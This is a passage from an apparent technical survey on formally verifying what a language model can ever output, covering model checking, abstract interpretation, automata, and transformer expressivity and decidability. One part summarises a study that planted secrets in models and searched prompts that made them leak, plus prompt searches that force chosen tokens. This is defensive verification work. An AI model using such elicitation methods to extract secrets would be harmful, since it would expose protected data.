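          L' --- k ---->  K' --- k ---> bad
             <-- a, b --

k generated from a prefix without an a:

start --> F  --- a ---->  H
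          |               |
          #               #
          |               |
          v               v
          F' --- a ---->  H'
          |
          +----- k ---->  bad

Loops: L and L' on a and b; K on k; F on b and k;
       F' on b; H, H' and bad on a, b and k.
```

In the upper automaton, K and K′ mean that the last token is k. In the lower one, H and H′ mean that the prefix contains an a. The only final state is "bad". The separator doesn't reset anything, so the automata also detect a generated k that follows a k at the end of the prompt.

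For the claim about k after k, the product with the reachable set has eight reachable pairs. Before the separator, they are N with L, Nk with K, A with L, and Ak with K. After it, they are the same four pairs with primes. The toy can generate k only from A′, which is paired only with L′. Generating k there leads to Ak′ with K′, so "bad" is unreachable and the claim is true.

The other product also has eight reachable pairs. Before the separator, N and Nk occur with F, and A and Ak occur with H. After the separator, A′ occurs only with H′, and k does not lead from H′ to "bad". So the toy never generates k from a prefix without an a.

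### Why the generation loop is the easy part

The construction works for any model whose guard languages are regular. We run the DFAs for all the guard languages in parallel, so that their combined state determines which tokens are admissible. We then make two copies of this combined DFA, as in the toy example. The resulting automaton for the reachable set has only twice as many states as the combined DFA, and building it requires no iteration or guessing.

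This is possible because generation changes a string only at its end. Similar systems have been familiar in verification since the 1990s. A pushdown system models a program whose functions call one another. It records unfinished calls on a stack, adding and removing symbols only at the top. Köcher and Kuske recount Caucal's result that if such a system starts from a regular set, the set it can reach is also regular.

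In an ordinary pushdown system, the next step depends only on the top of the stack and a finite control state, whereas a language model's next token may depend on the whole prefix. *Model-Checking LTL with Regular Valuations for Pushdown Systems* (Schwoon, Esparza and Kucera, 2001) studies a version closer to text generation, motivated by programs, such as some written in Java, that check the permissions of every function on the stack before they continue. In this version, certain steps require a DFA to accept, or to reject, the entire stack. This DFA serves the same purpose as one for a guard language. One of the paper's constructions stores the DFAs' states on the stack next to each symbol, so that the next step again depends only on the top symbol and the control state.

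Their algorithms also check claims about whole runs, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". The running time grows only linearly with the number of combined DFA states, but with 50,257 tokens and a two-state DFA for each guard language, there could be up to 2^50,257 of those states. The toy avoids this because one small DFA describes all its guard languages. A trained model's guard languages would also need to share a lot of structure to avoid it.

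For some claims, the analyst doesn't need all the guard languages. Suppose the output must never contain the token sequence s₁s₂…s_n, and users may type any tokens. If the model generates this sequence after the prompt u and some earlier output v, it can also generate it immediately after the prompt uv. The claim is therefore false exactly when some prefix w satisfies all of these conditions:

- s₁ is admissible after w,
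- s₂ is admissible after ws₁,
- and so on, up to s_n after ws₁…s_{n−1}.

This needs the guard languages of at most n different tokens. If the forbidden text can be split into tokens in several ways, the analyst repeats the check for each split. The shortcut often fails for chat assistants, because their software puts special markers between the user's text and the model's output. If users cannot type these markers, they may be unable to send uv as a prompt, and the analyst has to use the full automaton.

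The guard languages are hard to obtain. For a program that manipulates strings, an analyst can usually read the transducer off the code. A trained transformer has no such code, so the analyst has to derive the guard languages from its arithmetic or approximate them. If an approximate guard language contains every prefix in the true one, the same construction over-approximates the reachable set, and any proof based on it is sound.

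### Existing work on language models

No published work appears to apply regular model checking to a neural language model. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) combines transducers with language models, but it does so to turn a model over one kind of string into a model over another.

The closest applications check one prompt at a time. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds a tree of likely continuations for a given prompt, up to a fixed length. At each step it keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability or their number reaches a chosen limit, and sends all other tokens to a dead end. For the model Gemma, the three most likely tokens had a total probability of 90% on average. A standard verification program then computes the probability of reaching, say, a biased text within the kept part of the tree.

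In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) applied a similar method to a small GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing steps. The model has a vocabulary of 53 tokens and only 7,840 possible inputs. They dropped every token with a probability below 0.5% and every path with a total probability below 0.01%. For versions trained on at least 10% of the data, they found no forbidden ordering of steps among the remaining continuations, but they point out that the dropped continuations could contain one.

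A guarantee over all prompts to this planner might not need automata. If the decoding rule also excluded tokens below 0.5%, and the analysis kept every remaining path, someone could check all 7,840 inputs individually, provided the trees stayed small enough. Each input took less than a second in the experiments.

This would not work for their other model, which generates descriptions of molecules from a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Building the tree for one short prompt took eight minutes on average, with outputs of at most 20 tokens. At that speed, the roughly 7.3 million two-token prompts would take more than a century on the same laptop.

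## Approximating sets of strings and checking alarms: abstract interpretation

Computing a model's reachable strings exactly requires exact guard languages, which nobody can extract from a trained transformer. A proof would still be sound if it used larger sets that contain the exact ones. Researchers who analyse ordinary string-handling programs often cannot compute exactly which strings a program produces either, so they use abstract interpretation, the theory behind Cousot's picture of a region that contains every possible execution.

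### Descriptions instead of sets

A program might start with the empty string, append ab an unknown number of times and print the result. It can print the empty string, ab, abab and so on. An analysis replaces this infinite set with a description from an abstract domain, a fixed collection of descriptions that each cover a set of strings. In a very simple domain, each description is a set of characters and covers all strings that use no other characters.

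The analysis then runs the program on descriptions. Write γ(d) for the set of strings that the description d covers. If the program applies an operation f to a string, the analysis applies a corresponding operation F to the description. F is sound if

f(γ(d)) ⊆ γ(F(d)) for every description d.

In other words, if d covers a string, F(d) must cover the string that the operation produces from it. For the operation "append ab", F adds a and b to the set of characters.

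To handle the loop, the analysis applies F repeatedly, combining each result with the previous description, until the description stops changing and is therefore a fixed point. In the example, the set of characters starts empty, becomes {a, b} after one round and stays the same after the next. This fixed point covers the initial string, and another round adds nothing to it, so it covers everything the program can print. This proves that the program never prints the character <, but not that it never prints aa, because aa uses only a and b.

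Textbook versions of the theory often assume that every set of strings has a best description, the smallest one that covers it. Automata don't always provide one. Any regular language that contains all the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on also contains some other string, and removing that string leaves a smaller regular language that still covers the set. In *Static Program Analysis for String Manipulation Languages*, Arceri and Mastroeni (2018) point out that the analysis can still be sound without a best description.

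### What different domains keep

*Twinning automata and regular expressions for string static analysis* (Negrini, Arceri and colleagues, 2020) compares six domains on four small programs. One program adds either " passed" or " failed" to "substring test" and keeps only the middle, either "ring test pas" or "ring test fai". Another joins an unknown list of names with commas. The table shows how each domain describes the first program's result and how long it takes to analyze the second.

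| Domain | What it keeps | Description of the cut-out text | Time for the list of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | the beginning that all the strings share | "ring test", then anything | 0.08 s |
| Suffix | the ending that they share | any string | 0.09 s |
| Character inclusion | which characters must occur and which may | any mix of the characters in both texts | 0.09 s |
| Bricks | a row of blocks, each a finite set of strings that may repeat | exactly the two strings | 0.19 s |
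| Automata | a DFA over characters | exactly the two strings | 227 s |
| Tarsis | an automaton over whole strings | exactly the two strings | 0.30 s |

Only the last two domains gave the expected results on all four programs. For the list of names, only they could prove that the output always contains the word "People", which the program writes at the start.

Unknown text is what makes ordinary automata slow. An automaton over characters represents an unknown string with a loop that has a transition for every possible character, and later operations have to process all of them. Tarsis, the domain that Negrini and colleagues introduced, instead has a single symbol for "any string". The loop would be a bigger problem for a language model, because it would need a transition for every token, and GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens. Compact encodings also help. Yu, Alkhalaf and colleagues, in *Automata-Based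 Symbolic String Analysis for Vulnerability Detection*, write each character as 8 bits and store the transitions as decision diagrams over those bits, which share common parts. Sixteen bits would be enough for GPT-2's vocabulary.

A domain can also keep a list of possible strings, up to a maximum number, and switch to "any string" when the list overflows. Christensen, Møller and Schwartzbach used such a domain in an earlier tool. In *Precise Analysis of String Expressions* (2003), they write that it switched to this value "at the slightest provocation", and they replace it with regular languages.

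### Widening

An analysis with character sets always stops, because a set of characters can only grow until it contains the whole alphabet. Automata, however, can grow forever. For the program that appends ab, each round of the analysis adds a longer string and two more states to the automaton.

Widening stops this growth by merging states. In a common version, which Arceri and Mastroeni use for a language modelled on JavaScript, the analyst picks a number n, and the analysis merges any states from which the automaton accepts the same strings of length at most n. Here is the automaton for the example after two rounds:

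```
start --> 0 --a--> 1 --b--> 2 --a--> 3 --b--> 4

Final states: 0, 2 and 4.
```

Take n = 1. From states 0, 2 and 4, the only string of at most one letter that the automaton accepts is the empty string. From states 1 and 3, the only one is b. Merging each group leaves two states:

```
start --> E --- a ---> O
            <-- b ---

Final state: E.
```

This automaton accepts (ab)\*, which is exactly what the program can print. Another round adds nothing, so the analysis stops.

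Merging states never removes a string, because every path through the old automaton is still a path through the new one. That makes widening sound, but it can add strings that the program cannot produce. Suppose the program instead puts an a at the front and a b at the end in every round. After three rounds, the automaton accepts the empty string, ab, aabb and aaabbb:

```
start --> 0 --a--> 1 --a--> 2 --a--> 3
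                   |        |        |
                   b        b        b
                   v        v        v
                   6 <--b-- 5 <--b-- 4

Final states: 0 and 6.
```

With n = 1, the groups are {0, 6}, {1, 5} and {2, 3, 4}. From the states in the last group, the automaton accepts no string of fewer than two letters. Call the merged states P, Q and R:

```
start --> P --- a ---> Q --- a ---> R
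            <-- b ---    <-- b ---

Loops: R on a and on b.  Final state: P.
```

From R, the letter b can lead to R or to Q, and the automaton accepts a string if any path for it ends in P. The result is a fixed point and covers everything the program can produce, but it also accepts aabbb and abab. It still proves that the output never starts with b. No DFA could have kept the numbers of a's and b's equal, but the analysis also lost the fact that a never follows b, which the regular language a\*b\* would have kept.

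A larger n merges fewer states and so loses less precision, as *SEA* (2017) points out for a similar analysis of JavaScript-like programs. For any fixed n, states can differ by only finitely many sets of short strings, so the automaton cannot grow forever.

Stranger, the tool of Yu and colleagues, has two widening rules. The more precise rule might keep the analysis from ever finishing, so Stranger switches to the coarser one after five rounds. In eight web applications, it needed an average of about three rounds for each of the 184 places where a string depended on itself through a loop. Christensen and colleagues instead turn the program into a grammar and then convert the grammar into a regular language in one step. For a recursive program that builds sums such as a+a+a, the conversion gives a(+a)\*, which is exact.

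### False alarms in practice

Published evaluations report few false alarms on small programs. Christensen and colleagues checked nine Java programs that build database queries, and compared the possible queries with a 631-state DFA for common query syntax. The analysis reported two errors, and both were real. One was a serious security flaw, in which a program copied an email address from a web form straight into a query.

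*Static Approximation of Dynamically Generated Web Pages* (Minamide, 2005) describes sets of strings with context-free grammars, which can match the number of a's to the number of b's. Minamide's tool analyses programs in PHP, a language for generating web pages. It still raises false alarms because it ignores the conditions of if-statements. In one program, two if-statements with opposite conditions each opened a bold section, and a single tag later closed it. The tool treated it as possible that both or neither would run, so it reported mismatched tags. Minamide found this kind of false alarm in only one program. More precise descriptions can also take much longer to compute. Another program applied 17 text replacements in a row to the same variable, and the grammar grew to almost seven million rules. Its analysis took 82 minutes, while the five other programs took less than 40 seconds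 each.

Stranger checks whether a PHP program can output text containing `<script`, which would let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. For example, it can find a bug in a filter meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. The programmer wrote `.-@` to allow a full stop, a hyphen and an at sign, but in a regular expression this can mean every character between the full stop and the at sign, including `<`.

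To look for false alarms, Yu and colleagues added filters to four applications at the places where Stranger had reported vulnerabilities. Stranger then proved three of them safe against this attack but still raised 52 alarms for the fourth, a school management program. Yu and colleagues inspected these alarms and concluded that they could be false. Stranger didn't model some of PHP's built-in functions or the contents of the database, so it allowed for any string from either source. A simpler analysis, which tracks only whether user input reaches the output, raised 208 alarms for the four filtered applications.

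Assuming that an unknown component can return any string is always sound. An analyst could treat a language model this way, but the analysis would then report every forbidden output as possible. A useful analysis has to keep some information about how the model's output depends on its prefix.

### Keeping only the last m tokens

An obvious choice is to describe a prefix by its last m tokens, or by the whole prefix if it is shorter. When the model appends a token, the new description depends only on the old one and that token, so the descriptions are the states of a finite automaton. The analyst must also decide which tokens each state admits. For the analysis to be sound, a state must admit every token that the model admits after at least one prefix with that description.

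For the toy model, which admits k when the prefix contains an a and does not end in k, the choice m = 1 gives four states:

| Last token | When the toy admits k | Does the analysis admit k? |
|---|---|---|
| none (empty prefix) | never | no |
| a | always | yes |
| b | if there is an earlier a, as in ab | yes |
| k | never | no |

The analysis admits k only after a or b, so it proves that the toy never generates k directly after k.

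The analysis cannot prove the other claim, that the toy never generates k from a prefix without an a. It raises a false alarm after the prompt b, admitting k because it cannot distinguish b from ab. With m = 2, it can distinguish b from ab, but not bb from abb. For any m, a prefix of m b's has the same last m tokens as an a followed by m b's. The toy admits k after the second prefix, so the analysis must admit it after both. A larger window therefore never removes the false alarm, even at 20 tokens, where the analysis has about 5.2 billion states.

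One extra bit is enough, if it records whether the prefix contains an a. Together with the last token, it gives six states:

| Last token | Has an a occurred? | Does the analysis admit k? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| a | yes | yes |
| b | no | no |
| b | yes | yes |
| k | no | no |
| k | yes | no |

This proves both claims. It also raises no false alarms on any other claim that a DFA can express, because the toy allows the same tokens after all prefixes with the same description. An abstraction is called complete if it loses no information about the property of interest. *Completeness of Abstract Domains for String Analysis of JavaScript Programs*, by Arceri, Olliaro and colleagues, studies when string domains are complete.

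### Replaying an alarm and refining the abstraction

We knew which bit to add because we had designed the toy. For other systems, false alarms can suggest what to add. Counterexample-guided refinement works like this:

1. Run the analysis. If it raises no alarm, the claim is true.
2. If it raises an alarm, replay the alarm on the real system. If the violation really happens, the claim is false.
3. If it does not happen, find the step that the analysis allowed and the real system does not.
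4. Refine the abstraction so that it no longer allows this step, and start again.

On the toy with m = 1, the alarm is that k can follow the prompt b. Replaying it shows that the toy does not admit k there. The analysis allowed this step because it treated b and ab alike, so the refinement has to separate them. Lengthening the window leads to a new alarm at bb, then bbb, and so on without end, whereas adding the bit for "contains an a" ends the process immediately. Both refinements remove the first alarm, so the analyst may not be able to tell from a single alarm which one to choose.

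Bouajjani, Habermehl and Vojnar (2004), in *Abstract Regular Model Checking*, combine this procedure with regular model checking. They apply the system's transducer as usual, but merge states of the resulting automaton after every step so that the computation always stops. If the analysis raises a false alarm, they change the merging rule.

The example is another row of processes that pass a baton, but this time the baton moves three places to the right at each step. The number of processes is a multiple of three, and the second process starts with the baton, so the initial set is 010(000)\*. The claim that the last process never gets the baton is true, because the baton reaches only places 2, 5, 8 and so on.

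The first merging rule is too coarse because it merges all the non-final states of the initial automaton, and the result accepts every string that ends in 0. One of these strings is 1000, from which the baton can reach the last place in one step. To check this alarm, the algorithm runs the transducer backwards from the forbidden strings and finds that none of the strings leading to them is in the initial set, so the alarm is false.

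The algorithm then refines its merging rule using the strings it found while working backwards. It now also requires that the same patterns from those strings can follow both states before it merges them. This time it merges only the first two states, which gives 0\*10(000)\*. In this set, the number of processes to the right of the baton is always one more than a multiple of three. Moving the baton three places reduces the number by three, so the set is a fixed point. The number is never zero, which proves the claim.

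This kind of refinement prevents the same faulty computation from happening twice, but new false alarms may keep appearing forever, since the general problem is undecidable. Bouajjani, Habermehl and Vojnar also tried rules that compare only the short pieces of text that can come just before or just after a state, and found them quite successful in practice. As with the closely related last-m-tokens abstraction, though, using longer pieces may never remove a false alarm.

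Approximation also made the method faster. In its best configurations, the prototype took 0.06 to 0.73 seconds on three mutual exclusion algorithms, while an earlier regular model checker took about 8 to 11 seconds on comparable versions.

### What changes with a transformer

A transformer's attention can use any earlier token in the prefix, so the last few tokens alone do little to limit what the model can do next. Suppose the window contains "The weather today is". The text before it might be an ordinary conversation, or an instruction to follow these words with "purple". A sound analysis has to consider every possible beginning, and it must admit "purple" if even one of them makes that word admissible.

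The prompt searches by Bhargava and colleagues suggest that this happens often. Adding ten or fewer tokens before a passage could usually make any of the 75 highest-ranked next tokens the most likely one. Users can put far more than ten tokens before a passage, so a window abstraction of a chat model would probably allow nearly every token in every state and prove almost nothing.

Some transformers limit how far back each layer can attend. If each of L layers can use only the current position and the w − 1 before it, the next token depends on at most the last L(w − 1) + 1 tokens, provided that the model uses only relative positions. A window of that size would lose nothing, but with 32 layers and w = 4,096, it would be 131,041 tokens long.

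Even short windows have far too many states. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 1.3 × 10^14 possible three-token windows. A plain table recording whether the analysis admits each of the 50,257 tokens after each window would take up about 800,000 terabytes. Sorting similar tokens into ten groups, such as digits, punctuation and line breaks, would reduce the number of states to 1,000. But each state would then cover many more prefixes, so the analysis would have to admit even more tokens.

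The answers are also hard to obtain. To exclude a token t from the state for a window s, the analyst has to prove that t is inadmissible after every prefix that ends in s, which is itself a guarantee over all prompts. Sampling can show that the analysis must admit t, but it cannot justify excluding t, so the analyst cannot fill in the table this way.

Adding a bit, as in the toy example, does not avoid this problem. For example, the analyst might suspect that a model outputs a certain tool's name only if the name has already appeared in the prefix. A DFA can track whether it has. The analyst would then have to prove that, while the bit is "no", the model never admits the name's first token or never completes the name after starting it. The abstraction can express these conditions, but proving them requires analyzing the model's weights.

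Refinement is harder too. Replaying one prompt takes little compute, and if the forbidden output appears, the claim is false. But an alarm from a window abstraction usually covers infinitely many prompts with the same ending, so showing that one is harmless doesn't rule out the others. Bouajjani, Habermehl and Vojnar can dismiss a whole set of prompts at once by running a transducer backwards. A transformer has no such transducer, so the analyst must either convert the network exactly into an automaton or compute numerical bounds on its activations that hold for every prompt in the set.

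## Converting a transformer into an exact automaton

If a transformer had an exact automaton of manageable size, an analyst could use it to find the transformer's guard languages and check claims without false alarms. An exact automaton always exists for a model with a limited context, but the obvious one is far too large to build. If prefixes can be any length, whether an exact automaton exists depends on how the transformer computes attention and rounds numbers.

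### Models with a limited context

GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so a table listing the admissible tokens for each prefix would need about 10^4814 entries. A DFA with one state per prefix would be just as large. A much smaller DFA might exist, since many prefixes may allow exactly the same continuations, but an analyst would have to identify those prefixes to build it.

A table is practical if there are only a few thousand prompts. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in language models and ran all 4,096 prompts of a small prompt grammar for each secret. In 30 cases, at least one prompt made a model reveal its secret under greedy decoding. Testing only 256 randomly chosen prompts would have missed every leak in about 41% of these cases.

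Feng and Stiller also describe a kind of transformer that an algorithm can check without trying every prompt. Each layer before the last uses only a short window of tokens. The last layer has a single attention head, which uses the whole prefix and returns a weighted mean A/B, where A and B are sums over the positions of the prompt and B is positive. Suppose the model outputs one token if β + A/B is positive, for some number β, and another token otherwise. Since B is positive, β + A/B has the same sign as βB + A, which is a single sum with one term per position.

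Once the last few tokens of the prompt are fixed, each term depends only on a few neighbouring tokens. The algorithm can therefore build the prompt from left to right and keep only the best total for each window of recent tokens. The user can supply a finite automaton that specifies which prompts are allowed. For a fixed vocabulary and short enough windows, the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

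The method fails with a second head, because the sign of β + A₁/B₁ + A₂/B₂ depends on products of sums, which no longer split into one term per position. Feng and Stiller prove that exact checking with two heads is co-NP-complete. Unless NP = co-NP, some true guarantees therefore have no proof that is both short and quick to check. The same holds for two layers that use the whole prefix, even with one head each. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 such layers with 12 heads each.

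### Recurrent networks have finitely many states

Results about prefixes of any length also matter for models with a limited context, because one automaton that covers all lengths may be much smaller than the table.

A recurrent neural network (RNN), an older design than the transformer, reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-length list of numbers. If the list has D numbers of k bits each, the network can be in at most 2^(kD) states, as Bergsträßer and colleagues note, so an exact automaton always exists. With 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, the bound is 2^65,536 states, or about 10^19,728. The network may never reach most of these states, but we can't tell which ones from the bound alone.

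A transformer keeps vectors for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the prefix even if each number has only 16 bits. A finite automaton has fixed memory, so showing that it can match the transformer's behavior requires a proof.

### Hard attention and temporal logic

An attention head scores every position it can attend to, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights, and returns the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. In a unique-hard-attention transformer, the head instead returns the vector at the highest-scoring position. If several positions tie, a fixed rule picks the leftmost or the rightmost.

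*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) studies such transformers without position encodings, the extra numbers that most models use to represent each token's position. Its main results use strict masking, which in a language model means that each position attends only to earlier positions, not to itself.

Only finitely many vectors can occur in these transformers, however long the prefix is. The toy model has three vectors before the first layer, one per token in its vocabulary. A layer's output at a position depends on the position's own vector and on the vector that the head returns, or on the position's own vector alone if there is no earlier position. With one head per layer, there are at most 3 × 4 = 12 vectors after one layer and 12 × 13 = 156 after two.

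Yang and colleagues connect these transformers to linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas are true or false at each position of a string. The simplest formulas check which token is at the position, and "and", "or" and "not" combine formulas. LTL also has operators that refer to other positions:

- "φ since ψ" is true if ψ was true at some earlier position and φ has been true at every position in between.
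- "φ until ψ" is the mirror image, for later positions.
- "Past φ" is true if φ was true at any earlier position. It is a special case of "since".

Yang and colleagues prove that these transformers recognize exactly the languages that LTL can define, which are the star-free languages. A language is star-free if we can build it from finite sets of strings using union, concatenation and complement, but not the star. For example, (ab)\* is star-free despite its usual notation, because it contains exactly the strings that do not start with b, do not end in a, and contain neither aa nor bb. The set (aa)\* is not star-free. Neither is the set of strings with an even number of a's, so no transformer of this kind can recognize it, although a two-state DFA can.

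All star-free languages are regular, so these transformers have regular guard languages. One layer is enough for the toy model. The head scores a as 1 and b and k as 0, with ties going to the rightmost position. Token k is admissible if the last token is a, or if the last token is b and the head returns an a. These conditions cover 5 of the 12 combinations of last token and head output. In LTL, the guard language of k is "(a or past a) and not k", evaluated at the last token.

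### Softmax attention in fixed precision

Real transformers use softmax attention. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) keep strict masking and omit position encodings, but use softmax attention in fixed precision. They prove that these transformers can recognize exactly the languages definable in LTL with "past" as the only temporal operator. Partially ordered DFAs, which never return to a state after leaving it, recognize the same languages.

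In Li and Cotterell's model of arithmetic, very small softmax weights round to zero, so only a limited number of positions can have non-zero weights. This seems to rule out even "past a", since a head that spreads its attention evenly over too many a's would give them all zero weight.

Using two layers avoids this problem. Suppose attention fails whenever it has to attend to more than one position, and the string is ababa. The first layer finds an earlier a at positions 2 and 3, but fails at positions 4 and 5, which each have two earlier a's. The model then marks every a for which the first layer found an earlier a, which here is only the one at position 3. The second layer looks for an earlier mark and finds it at positions 4 and 5. Combining the two layers gives the right answer at every position. The number of marks stays small because the first layer stops finding earlier a's once there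 are too many.

The toy's DFA is not partially ordered, since it can move back and forth between A and Ak. A softmax language model can still implement the toy, because it computes its next-token scores at the last token and can read that token directly. From earlier tokens, it only has to track whether an a has occurred, which remains true after the first a.

To test the theory, Li and Cotterell trained five-layer transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and evaluated them on strings of 41 to 500. The models gave their answers at an extra end symbol, so they could not read the last real symbol directly. The table gives the best accuracy over 15 runs for some of the languages.

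| Strings to accept | Possible in theory? | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| contain an a | yes | 100% |
| begin with b | yes | 100% |
| contain an a and, somewhere later, a b | yes | 100% |
| consist of ab repeated | no | 87.7% |
| end with b | no | 64.8% |
| contain an even number of b's | no | 52.1% |

For comparison, they trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which reached 100% on all of these languages.

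Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) show in *Unique Hard Attention* that softmax attention in this setting can recognize the same languages as hard attention that breaks ties by choosing the leftmost token. Hard attention that chooses the rightmost token can recognize more. For example, if all scores are equal, such a head returns the vector of the token just before the current one. Jerad and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why trained transformers struggle on a task where they must find the most recent of several "write" instructions.

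Some transformers combine heads that attend to the whole prefix with heads that attend only to the last few tokens. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) identifies the part of temporal logic that has the same expressive power as these transformers at fixed precision, so they are also equivalent to finite automata.

### Small transformers that need huge automata

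An exact automaton may exist and still be too large to build. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove this with small hard-attention transformers that accept only very long strings. If a DFA accepts at least one string, it accepts one shorter than its number of states, because a shortest path to a final state never visits a state twice. A DFA that accepts only very long strings must therefore have very many states.

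Their introductory example is a language whose strings count from 0 to 15 in binary, with a letter after each number:

```
0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b# ... 1111b#
```

Earlier layers copy the four bits before each # into that #'s vector. At each #, a head then returns the vector of the previous #, so the transformer can compare the two numbers. The second number is one larger than the first if one bit changes from 0 to 1, all bits to its right change from 1 to 0, and all bits to its left stay the same. Another head checks that each letter is allowed to follow the one before it.

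Every accepted string has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols in total. With 20 bits, each accepted string would have about 23 million symbols, while the transformer's size grows only polynomially with the number of bits.

To force even longer strings, Bergsträßer and colleagues let the counter restart at zero whenever it reaches its maximum. Each pass of the counter forms a row, and the number in front of each letter gives its column. With an n-bit counter, a string can describe a grid with 2^n columns and any number of rows.

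The transformer has to compare each letter with the letter in the same column of the previous row, which may be millions of symbols back. One head can find it. If the current column number has bits x₁…x_n and an earlier one has bits y₁…y_n, the head uses the score

Σ (x_i·y_i + (1 − x_i)(1 − y_i)),

which counts the matching bits. The score is highest when the columns are the same, and the rightmost tie-breaking rule then picks the most recent row.

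The rows can now record the steps of a simple machine, with one memory cell per column, and the transformer can check that each row follows from the one before. Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a machine that counts in binary from zero to the largest number with 2^n bits, and the transformer accepts only complete runs. The transformer's size is polynomial in n, but a run takes at least 2^(2^n) steps. For n = 10, a run takes more than 10^308 steps, so a DFA for the same language needs more than 10^308 states.

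Any LTL formula or recurrent network for this language has to be exponentially large in n. For n = 16, the network would need more than 65,536 bits of memory, which is more than 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold.

### Translating a hard-attention transformer

Bergsträßer and colleagues also show how to translate any hard-attention transformer into LTL. For each layer and each vector v, they write a formula that is true at exactly the positions where the layer outputs v. Before the first layer, the formula checks whether the token is one whose vector is v.

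For a masked attention layer with rightmost ties, a position has the vector u and receives the vector r from the head exactly when

- its own vector is u,
- r occurred at an earlier position, and every vector since then has had a lower score,
- no vector before that position had a higher score.

The operators "since" and "past" can express the last two conditions. The formula for v is then the "or" of the formulas for all pairs of u and r from which the layer computes v.

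In a language model, the last layer's vector at the last token determines all the next-token probabilities. An analyst can therefore get a token's guard language by taking the disjunction of the last layer's formulas for all vectors at which the decoding rule allows that token.

The size of these formulas depends on how many vectors can occur. In the calculation that gave 12 and 156, the count roughly squares at every layer, giving a doubly exponential bound. Bergsträßer and colleagues improve this bound by proving that every number in the computation needs only polynomially many bits. At most exponentially many vectors can then occur, so the LTL formula has at most exponential size. Converting LTL into an automaton can add another exponential, so the automaton has at most doubly exponential size.

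### The cost of checking

The emptiness problem is to decide whether a transformer accepts any string. If the transformer recognizes the guard language of a forbidden token and that language is empty, the token is never admissible.

For hard-attention transformers in general, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory exponential in the input size, and the complete problems are the hardest of these. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve them, whether or not P = NP. Deciding whether two transformers recognize the same language is also EXPSPACE-complete. Exponential memory is enough because an algorithm can generate the automaton's states as it needs them, without storing the whole automaton.

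The hardness proof finds the previous row with an attention head that breaks ties to the right. A head that breaks ties to the left would always return the first row. If all heads break ties to the left and see only earlier positions, the emptiness problem is in NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time, which is contained in EXPSPACE. The bound is lower because the translation then needs only the "past" operator, and deciding whether any string satisfies a formula with only this operator is NP-complete.

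Leftmost hard attention and fixed-precision softmax can recognize the same languages, but converting one into the other may make the transformer much larger, so the NEXP bound does not automatically apply to softmax. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves the bound directly for some softmax transformers. These are encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole string, and they use fixed-width arithmetic and position encodings that repeat at a fixed interval. With arbitrary position encodings, the problem is still decidable but at least as hard as every problem in NEXP.

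### Undecidability when precision can grow

Many theoretical papers let the number of bits grow with the length of the string. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that emptiness can then be undecidable, even if this growth is only logarithmic. Their proof uses powerful position encodings and a form of hard attention that averages over ties. Limiting the length of the string makes the problem decidable again.

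*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves undecidability for a much simpler model, a softmax transformer with two attention layers, no position encodings and no masking. The proof relies on multiplying token counts. For example, the string aabbb with an end marker has six positions. A head that averages over all positions can compute the share of a's, 2/6. The transformer keeps this value at the three positions with a b and replaces it with zero elsewhere. Averaging over all positions again gives (3 × 2/6)/6 = 6/36, which is the number of a's times the number of b's, divided by the square of the length.

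A transformer can evaluate any polynomial in the token counts by repeating this step and adding the results. For example, it can accept exactly the strings with x a's and y b's for which x² = 2y² + 1, such as aaabb. No algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, so none can decide for every such transformer whether it accepts at least one string. Two layers are enough because any polynomial equation can be rewritten as a system of quadratic ones.

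Deployed models round every number to a fixed number of bits, so this theorem does not apply to them. They may still count well at practical lengths. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained small softmax encoders to check whether the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. The best encoders were at least 99% accurate on strings of up to 500 symbols and at least 94% on strings of 501 to 1,000. Even for k = 1, a DFA that is correct on all strings of up to 1,000 symbols needs at least 501 states, because it needs a different state for each count of a's from 0 to 500.

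### Are trained transformers hard to convert?

The hardness proofs use transformers designed to contain huge counters, which a trained transformer may not have. A problem can also be hard in general but easy in many cases that people care about. For example, deciding whether a logical formula can be true is NP-complete, but software routinely solves large instances from hardware design. Grivas and colleagues also used a linear programming test to prove, for some trained translation models, that greedy decoding never outputs certain tokens.

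Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether training can produce such compact counters and describe the evidence as mixed. They suggest looking for kinds of transformers that cannot contain large counters and may therefore be easier to verify.

However, a trained transformer without large counters might still need a huge automaton, because an exact automaton has to reproduce the model's mistakes. Li and Cotterell trained language models to follow a three-state DFA that is not partially ordered. The best model predicted an allowed symbol 98.3% of the time, and the vectors inside the model for different DFA states were mixed together. An exact automaton would have to describe when the model breaks the DFA's rule, which could take far more than three states.

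The translation into LTL is also impractical for large models, whether or not they contain counters. It goes through every vector that the number format allows, and a vector of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values. Considering only the vectors that can occur would help, but there could still be too many. The output of a single layer with 12 hard-attention heads depends on the current token and up to 12 others, so GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows up to 50,257^13, or about 10^61, combinations.

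### Differences from deployed models

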